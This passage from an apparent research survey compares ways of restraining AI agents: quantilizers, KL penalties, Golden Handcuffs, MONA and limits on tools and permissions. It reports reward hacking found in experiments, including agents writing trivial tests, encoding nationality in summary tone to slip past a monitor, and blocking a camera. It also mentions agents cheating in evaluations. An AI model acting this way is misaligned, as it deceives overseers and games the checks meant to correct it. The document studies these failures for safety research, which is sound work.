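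Quantilizing whole plans restores the original guarantee. The agent draws complete twenty-step plans from the base policy, ranks them, and picks from the best tenth, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. But this makes the agent much less useful. Suppose the scores of the twenty steps are independent and add up, and each has a standard deviation of one point. Quantilizing each step separately gains about 20 × 1.75 = 35 points over the base policy. A plan's total score has a standard deviation of only √20 ≈ 4.5 points, because good and bad steps partly cancel out, so picking from the best tenth of plans gains about 8 points.

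In this example, protecting against harmful combinations loses more than three quarters of the gain, and the share lost grows with the length of the task. Over T steps, whole-plan quantilizing gains 1/√T as much as step-by-step quantilizing, or about 3% as much for an agent that makes a thousand tool calls. The real fraction would be higher if good steps tended to occur together, as they would if some engineers were better than others.

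### Three games

The most direct test of quantilizers is still a small one from 2019. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, first worked out when a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. He splits true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the designers forgot to include. People demonstrate the task, and their demonstrations lose at most k points on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only do harm, then

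true performance ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q

Suppose the demonstrations' proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 1. Imitation averages 50 on the proxy and guarantees 49 points of true performance. With q = 0.1 the guarantee rises to 95 − 10 = 85, but with q = 0.01 it falls to 99.5 − 100 = −0.5. The guarantee is highest at q ≈ 0.14. If k were 50 or more, it would be highest at q = 1, so the agent should simply imitate.

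The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can also do good, and disappears if that good has no limit. Rare, enormous benefits may then have offset enormous harms in the demonstrations, and a quantilizer might repeat the harms without the benefits. If neither good nor harm is limited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers unlimited good and harm the more realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions may affect the far future.

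Carey then built three tasks by giving existing simulated games misleading proxy rewards:

| Task | Proxy reward | True performance | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance travelled | About 3,800 |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

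The Mountain Car demonstrations came from someone playing by hand. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper ones in about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public dataset. To build a quantilizer, Carey kept the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate them. This method quantilizes whole runs, so it avoids the multiplying limit. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and another agent to maximise the proxy using standard reinforcement learning.

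The maximisers gamed all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement over imitation in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

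These results are almost the reverse of what the theory predicts. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, but the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part can only do harm. Hopper probably did well because the human players who leaned forward also tended to perform well, so selecting for lean also selected for skill. The number of demonstrations may have mattered too. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 runs to learn from in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A strict cut needs many demonstrations, which would be expensive to collect for month-long software projects.

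### When the best-scoring actions are the harmful ones

A quantilizer can stay within its limit and still be useless. Suppose one in ten of the engineers' repairs passes the tests by weakening them, and these repairs score higher than all the legitimate ones. With q = 0.1, the agent weakens the tests every time. The guarantee permits this because it allows a tenfold increase, from 10% to 100%. Raising q to 0.5 would cut the share of bad repairs to 20% but admit many mediocre ones. There may be no value of q that avoids both problems, and a developer can't tell from the proxy score alone whether one exists.

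Taylor hoped that a quantilizer would avoid handing its job to a maximiser, because the base policy would rarely produce such a plan. That was a safer assumption in 2015 than it is today, when engineers routinely use coding agents. If 5% of the plans in the base policy involve handing the repair to an unrestricted agent, and those plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose one of them half the time. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove such plans from the base policy beforehand.

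Another objection compares quantilizers with optimisers that can send only very short messages. On average, it takes 1/q random draws from the base policy to get one in its top fraction q. Identifying that draw by its position in a fixed random list therefore takes about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. An optimiser limited to about that many bits could score as well as the quantilizer. The objection concludes that if we doubt short messages alone would make a superintelligence safe, we should also doubt that quantilizers are safe.

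The resemblance is loose. It ignores a constant number of extra bits, which could easily exceed 3.3, and it concerns scores rather than harm. The two systems would be equally dangerous only if the base policy gave a reasonable probability to every strategy with a short description, including strange ones. An imitation of human engineers might not, although the proof about KL penalties below gives some reason to worry that it would.

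### Aiming for a range

A designer can stop treating a higher score as better, rather than ranking actions and cutting off the list. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and the agent must make its expected totals fall inside that set. A shopping agent, for instance, might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

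In rough outline, when the method uses a single measure, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest totals it can expect from each state and after each action. Suppose the billing agent should close six bugs on average. It picks any candidate action and finds that even the lowest total it can expect after that action is eight. It then looks for a second action with a lower total, perhaps three, and chooses the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. The total for the action it takes, eight or three, becomes its new target, and it repeats the process in the next state.

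If the aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct, the expected total will be acceptable. But an agent that averages six closed bugs a day may close twelve on half of its days and none on the others. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest choosing actions that keep the variation low. Since the agent is free to choose among candidate actions, they would also have it favour safe ones, such as those that keep it close to a default policy or out of positions from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against fully maximising any of these safety measures, since that could bring back the original problem.

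This goes further than satisficing. A satisficer told to close at least six bugs may still close as many as it can, whereas an aspiration can include an upper limit. The limit makes the agent less useful when it could safely have closed ten bugs but stops at six. The method also needs a model listing every possible state and the probability of every transition. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions, which is efficient for a small planning problem but impractical for a whole code repository. Dima and colleagues report preliminary signs that an agent could learn the necessary quantities for a single measure, but they report no comparison of its usefulness with a maximiser's.

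Jobst Heitzig, one of the designers, has since worked on a different objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that would increase people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. They return to maximising, though only softly, and suggest that this might be safer than maximising a utility function directly.

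### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling is a method for language models that resembles a quantilizer and is easy to implement. The language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. No answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, because it has only N chances to appear. Expected harm is therefore at most N times the base model's, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

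Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as N increases, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. In the typical case of reward hacking, it rises and then falls. That makes the best N easy to search for, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, found it in tests. But HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers, which are available for school mathematics but much harder to get for a year of billing maintenance.

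When answers are chosen by a reward model's score, accuracy can fall sharply as the number of candidate answers grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the model wrote 512 answers to each problem. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

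Yu and colleagues then added a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, so a large prediction error indicates an answer unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. Subtracting this error from the score raised peak accuracy on mathematics to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 answers. On the varied tasks, choosing among 512 answers by the combined score reached only 11.0%, while choosing by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, so the reward model was evidently a poor guide there.

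In these tests, restraint made the system more useful than an over-optimised one, but a developer who knew where usefulness peaked could have stopped optimising there. Yu and colleagues also criticise an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of answers close to the base model's. They find it too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including unusually good ones. Their tests cover single answers to questions and do not include agents that act.

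### The KL penalty on language models

Developers more often restrain language models with the KL penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model usually receives the reward once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty is applied at every token.

The penalty limits the agent's average departure from the base policy, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. This makes a big difference for rare disasters. KL divergence is usually measured in nats, each corresponding to a factor of e ≈ 2.7 in probability. Suppose the base policy leaks the customer database once in a million jobs. An agent allowed to depart from it by 10 nats in total could raise that probability to about 76%. A quantilizer with the same 10-nat limit has q = 1/22,026, so it could multiply the probability by at most 22,026, to 2.2%.

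A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking can also prevent learning. In an experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit its grader. Without regularisation, it hacked the reward in 49.8% of cases under the instructions used in training. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed the hacking but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. This supports DeepMind's pessimism about restraining everything uniformly. The loss isn't inevitable, because the paper's own regularisation method, PPR, suppressed the hacking and kept the gain in accuracy.

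Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) says the penalty kept the model from exploring diverse behaviour and took extra computation, because a second copy of the model had to run alongside the first. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that have left it out, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites researchers who consider it unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

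Other developers keep the KL penalty for a reason unrelated to safety. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a coefficient as low as β = 0.0001 prevented this. With that coefficient, a model that departs from its base policy by 10 nats loses only 0.001 points of reward, so the penalty would do almost nothing to discourage a hack that raises reward. Readers can therefore infer little about how restrained an agent is from the fact that its developer used a KL penalty.

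### The silent teacher

Even a strict KL limit may fail if the base policy only imitates the people the developer trusts. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, an imitator can't be certain about situations it has never seen. Suppose no engineer would ever disable the audit log, but the imitator, having seen limited data, assigns a 1% probability to disabling it. If an agent also disables the log 1% of the time, this adds nothing to its KL divergence from the imitator but makes its divergence from the engineers infinite.

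Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours short ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have. Another is that they behave this way until some event E first happens, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Before E, both fit the data equally well. The second is a longer program, but only by the length of the instructions for recognising E and maximising the reward.

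If those instructions take 20 extra bits, the imitator gives the second explanation at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the weight it gives the first. The agent can wait for E and then act on the second explanation for the rest of its life, using about 14 nats in total. More training data leaves the formula unchanged and only reduces the supply of simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that this supply runs out more slowly than any computable function can describe.

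To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the agent's base policy. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. An ordinary penalty per token was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a good strategy or so strong that the agent never learned. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

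With either budget, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not always bring about silence, but it used most of its budget trying.

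A budget of 10 nats should permit only behaviour that the base policy produces at least about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing, as the agent did, to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had stayed close to the base policy, which imitates people, but had moved much further from how people actually behave. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base policy's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

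Making the conversation longer without raising the budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20, because the agent used its budget mainly to switch to silence and then had longer to benefit. A penalty that looks strict when averaged over tokens can therefore be loose for an agent that works for days.

The experiment confirms that a reinforcement learning agent can find simple behaviour that is unlike a human's and that its base policy fails to rule out, but it doesn't establish the full theorem. The proof relies on a strategy being simple because it maximises the reward, and silence is simple for a different reason. The resulting behaviour was also rude at worst.

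The proposed fix is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations assign probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0 to disabling the audit log, the imitator uses 0, and an agent with a finite KL budget can then never disable the log. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. An earlier proof suggests that these requests become rare. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent an agent from performing at the highest levels, and they expect it to be "decently-superhuman" at best.

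### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same uncertainty about new situations as a safeguard. Its agent maximises reward nearly all the time and doesn't have to stay close to a base policy. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent gives some probability to a far worse reward, −L, that it has never received. After a long run of good rewards, it can gain little by trying something new and could lose much more.

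Let L be 999, and suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step from its usual work. A new scheme promises 1 per step but has some probability p of bringing −999 for ever. Its expected value is

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 999 = 1 − 1,000p

The scheme beats the usual work only if p is below one in 10,000. The agent hands control to a mentor if even its best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, which here means a feared disaster has a probability of at least 0.2%. The mentor is a trusted person or AI system that must know a safe action but needn't recognise every dangerous one. The agent also lets a mentor act at random times, to learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.

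The safety theorem concerns any event E that a short program can recognise from the history of actions and observations. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length of that program in bits and C is a constant, the optimising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. The reason mirrors the failure of the KL penalty. Among the agent's theories is one in which everything is normal until E happens, after which every reward is −L. No amount of experience before E can refute it, so with a large enough L the fear outweighs any possible gain. If the mentors would never delete the company's backups, and a short program can recognise the deletion, the agent won't delete them either.

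According to the capability theorem, the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The number of steps at which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps, so their share shrinks towards zero. The share of time it spends asking for help also shrinks towards zero. In principle, this design reduces usefulness much less than a strict KL limit does, because the agent can pursue reward freely in familiar situations.

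Under the schedule used in the proof, the agent relies on a mentor for a long time. It starts a period under a mentor at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. At γ = 0.99, a mentor would still be in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% of the time after a billion. A practical version could use a different schedule, but that would need a new proof.

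Raising L also extends safety to more complex events but weakens the theorem's guarantee on performance. Even if C were zero, L = 999 would cover only events that a program of just under 10 bits can recognise, and each extra bit doubles the L required. The theorem's limit on lost performance includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), which roughly quadruples when L doubles. With L = 999, that term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. This is a worst-case limit, and a real agent might learn far faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

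Ebtekar and Cohen have no experiments yet, and their agent cannot be computed exactly. They acknowledge that it treats good and bad novelty alike. If curing a disease would be an unprecedented event with a simple description, and no mentor could bring it about, the agent couldn't either. More adventurous mentors would loosen this restriction, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentors' own behaviour. The agent might also create a successor without the restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

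## How useful an agent remains when it is trained on short horizons

Quantilizers and KL penalties restrain every decision an agent makes. A short training horizon only keeps training from rewarding the agent for later outcomes, so the agent is still free to pursue a high score now.

Suppose the billing agent writes its own tests and then a repair that has to pass them. Thorough tests earn 0.9 for quality, and the repair then passes 70% of them, for a total of 1.6. Weak tests earn only 0.7, but any repair passes them all, for a total of 1.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the total, so weak tests become more common. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the agent needs at least two steps to get the high score and no single step would be enough.

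With the discount factor γ set to zero, only the tests' own score counts toward the agent's choice of tests, and thorough tests score higher, 0.9 to 0.7. But the agent also has no incentive to prepare for later steps. Reading the error logs brings no immediate reward, so training wouldn't reinforce it even if it doubled the chance of a successful repair.

### A forecast instead of the outcome

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which DeepMind researchers published in January 2025, combines a short training horizon with an overseer's approval. Google DeepMind favours this approach in its safety plan. MONA trains the agent on the overseer's forecast of how much each step will help, instead of on the later outcome.

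| Training method | What the agent maximises when it takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Reading the logs now earns approval, because an engineer can see why it helps.

Many developers already score individual steps, a practice called process supervision, but they usually train the agent to maximise the sum of those scores. Farquhar and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In their language-model experiments, both methods used the same step scores and differed only in whether later scores affected earlier actions.

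They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to control the current approval, for example by making a poor step sound convincing.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The first experiment resembles the billing example. Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems. The model first wrote ten tests, which a second copy scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first copy then wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave it something to learn.

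After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found the hack. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent had the higher measured score, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses did so in only 70% of cases. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

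The ordinary agent scored nearly 1 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone, probably because Gemini was already reluctant to mention it.

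The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. Each box earns 1 point, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn 2. By the designers' true standard, the second box loses a point, so the hack is worth 0. For approval, the researchers used the value that a well-behaved expert policy would assign to each position.

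*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the researchers' released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%. The last row below shows the average scores these rates give, leaving out a small penalty for each move.

| Experiment | Ordinary agent: measured | Ordinary agent: true | MONA agent: measured | MONA agent: true |
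|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and code | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Loan decisions | Nearly 1 | Invalid, since it relies on nationality | About 0.4 | About 0.4, the most possible without nationality |
| Boxes and camera | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper shows the coding scores only as curves, so the size of that gap is hard to state. In another run on the grid, the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always hacked, and the agent learned to stop. MONA can therefore remove hacking that an agent has already learned, as well as steer an agent away from discovering hacks.

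A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

The coding result also depended on the scorer. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan pointed out to Lindner, one of MONA's designers, that ten trivial tests can all be correct, so a scorer that checked only correctness would give them full marks. Lindner replied that the language model doing the scoring probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, much as a person would find identical ones odd. The team didn't run a version that scored correctness alone. MONA gives an agent no reason to prefer the hack, but it doesn't discourage the hack if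 the first step scores as well as honest work.

### Good strategies that the overseer misses

MONA improved true performance in the coding and grid experiments because the researchers had chosen rewards that ordinary training would exploit. With an accurate reward, ordinary training has the advantage, because it can discover strategies that nobody would have approved beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

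The mechanism that provides the protection also makes the agent less useful. Suppose a quick patch to the billing code is worth 0.6, however the work continues. Restructuring the code is worth 0.9 if the agent does the later steps, but only 0.4 if the company's engineers do them, because they wouldn't know how to exploit the new structure. If approval reflects what the engineers would achieve by continuing from each step, the agent learns to patch. Similarly, blocking the camera in the grid experiment earned little approval because the expert policy would not have gone on to push in a second box.

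The overseer can also fail to see that a piece of information matters. In the loan experiment, the summary had to contain the information needed for the decision, but MONA did not reward the summarising step for good decisions. Lindner was surprised that MONA worked without approval for including relevant information. He thinks it worked because each application contained only five to ten relevant facts, and the model could repeat them all. He would expect performance to drop if the applications were long and the summaries short.

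An overseer can, however, approve a strategy they couldn't have invented. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value an expert policy would then achieve, a perfectly trained MONA agent scores at least as well as the expert. Lindner says he can recognise excellent research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of. He expects MONA agents to become significantly superhuman, though not to match the best that outcome training could achieve with a good reward. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks even move 37 is a doubtful example of a good move that people can't recognise, because commentators began to see its point after it was played. Other surprising moves make sense to people only after they've looked about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

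### Approval that depends on outcomes

A developer could recover some of the lost strategies by giving the overseer better information about consequences. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to form approval, listed here from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Safest, but rejects steps that only the agent could make use of |
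| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Rewards only steps whose purpose the overseer can see |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves and looks at the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Close to ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
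| Lets the agent finish in reality | Identical to ordinary training |

The researchers tested a version of the fourth method on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy reacted to the tone without having been trained to. The researchers argue for the rest of the ranking but did not test most of it.

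Better foresight can therefore make an overseer less safe. Filan describes a dangerous middle range in which overseers know enough to predict that a plan will look successful, but not enough to see that it succeeds by bad means. For example, if an agent proposes a complicated company structure, its overseer may correctly forecast large profits but miss the fraud that produces them. The overseer would have no reason to approve the plan without foreseeing the profits, and would refuse it if they also foresaw the fraud. Lindner thinks this middle range is uncommon when a person thinks a plan through, but he agrees that a prediction market could have this problem.

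### How long one step can be

MONA does not discourage hacks that fit inside a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote good tests and then code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long code discouraged this.

Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, such as the user's next message. But a developer can group many of these exchanges into one step. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for perhaps an hour instead of a day before someone judges its approach. He would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

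If a hack takes the billing agent 30 tool calls from preparation to payoff, the two fall in different steps when each step is ten calls long, but can fit in the same step when each is 50. In that case, training can teach the hack just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. A developer who treats the whole job as one step and judges the finished result gets no protection. Shorter steps require more oversight, since a job of 600 calls needs 60 judgements at ten calls per step and only 12 at 50.

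On the grid, the researchers varied how many moves ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to the full 50. The agent began hacking once the horizon was long enough. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so the safe range shrank. Lindner recalls that it was still roughly 5 to 15 moves. Making the camera harder to block extended the safe range. A real developer wouldn't know how many moves a hack takes, and a real overseer's errors would probably be systematic, which could make them more dangerous than random ones.

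A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more useful. The paper includes a decision problem with two paths. As Lindner recalls, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always gives up reward in exchange for safety.

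An agent trained on a short horizon may still plan further ahead. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that a language model can plan because it has learned from the writing of people who plan. It might also have goals of its own and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. Training wouldn't reward the model for this, but might not remove the tendency.

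### Few tests since 2025

There is little independent evidence on MONA. Heath's study is the most direct follow-up, and its main comparison uses the original researchers' data instead of a full new run. Heath also replaced the ideal overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath attributes the low score to too little training, and warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reuses the loan task to study hidden messages, but does not test MONA.

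The original experiments were also far from commercial practice. Lindner told Filan that the team had first tried more realistic tasks but couldn't get ordinary multi-step training to work well enough on the language models of the time. He expected this to be much easier by 2025. But in the comments on the blog post, the core team said it had moved on to other work.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems' hacks detectable and not very harmful. Developers had little reason to accept a lower measured score to prevent them. That advice looks weaker now that agents work for much longer and Gray Swan has recorded some of them cheating in more than half of its test runs. But many of those cheats may take only a single step, and MONA would not prevent those.

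Developers have a separate reason to score agents step by step. A single score at the end of a long task gives little indication of which of hundreds of actions helped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, places this problem at the centre of current training research. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding segments of a solution let a model improve on extremely hard mathematics problems where rewarding only the final answer brought no progress. Lindner saw a related benefit in some MONA experiments, where agents found good first steps sooner and then explored from there. But collecting the approval takes substantial resources, and he considers overall efficiency an open question.

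Much of this research would not provide MONA's protection, because it calculates step scores from final results, and using those scores as MONA's approval would make the approval depend on outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach to avoid paying people to label each step. Scores from a separately trained model avoid the problem only if that model did not learn from outcomes, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that separately trained scoring models can be biased and open to reward hacking.

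A short horizon can also make an agent worse if the approval it is trained on is also short-sighted. Chatbot training resembles MONA in that people usually rate one reply at a time. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that such ratings favour replies that please the user now, often by agreeing, over replies that would serve the user in the long run. Raters asked to consider the long run might do better, but they would have to predict how a conversation affects someone months later.

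## What it costs to restrict an agent's actions, tools and learning

An agent trained on short horizons can still do anything its tools allow. A developer can instead leave the agent's training objective alone and restrict what it is able to do, or stop it from learning after release. For the billing agent, these restrictions could look like this:

| Restriction | For the billing agent | What the company gives up |
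|---|---|---|
| Forbidding an action | It can never issue a refund | Refunds that customers were owed |
| Limiting tools and permissions | It works on a copy of the code and can't read customer accounts | Diagnosing faults that appear only in real accounts |
| Requiring approval | An engineer confirms every change to the live database | The engineer's time |
| Cutting network access | It works without the internet | Current documentation and new software libraries |
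| Penalising side effects | Training charges it for disturbing things the task didn't involve | Some repairs that need wide changes |
| Freezing learning | Its weights stay as they were at release | Improvement from experience |

A side-effect penalty influences the agent through training, so the agent may still do the damage if the reward is high enough. If the agent instead lacks permission for an action, ordinary code blocks it whatever the agent has learned, provided that the code is correct.

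### From reading to acting

Agents can do much more than they could two years ago, so there is more to restrict. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The study sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. A language model did the sorting, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time.

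Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. A company that allowed its agents only to read and analyse would therefore have kept access to tools that made up 73% of downloads at the start, but only 35% at the end.

These shares are a rough guide to what agents do. A download shows that somebody installed a package of tools, not that an agent used it, and Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool in the package. A package installed only for its search function still raises the share of action tools if it includes editing tools. The data are also skewed towards software development, which accounts for about 90% of downloads. Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as editing files, but finance is an exception. The number of packages that can make payments increased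 from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. They are harder to restrict than tools with a single use. A company that doesn't want its agent to transfer cryptocurrency can leave out the transfer tool without losing anything else. But a browser can download either a file the agent needs or malware, so the company has to give up useful actions or allow a wide range of actions, including harmful ones. Stein suggests that future permissions could depend on what the agent is using the tool for, and that people should have to authenticate large financial transfers.

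The share of new tool packages with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. An agent that can run code could write a missing tool during a job, so a list of approved tools does little to restrict it. This is another reason why permissions matter more than the list of tools.

### When fewer tools cost less

Removing tools doesn't always make an agent less useful. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, with three sets of tools. The sets were the agent's usual tools, a command shell with some ways to read and search files, and a single tool that ran Python and shell code. Each agent attempted 93 self-contained computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software three times with each set, for a total of 3,474 attempts.

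The table compares the single tool with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper:

| Task | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computing | Codex | −6.7% | +2.5 |
| Software repair | Claude Code | +14.4% | −1.7 |
| Software repair | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 |

Only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% were statistically significant. The other two changes in cost and all the differences in pass rate could easily be due to chance.

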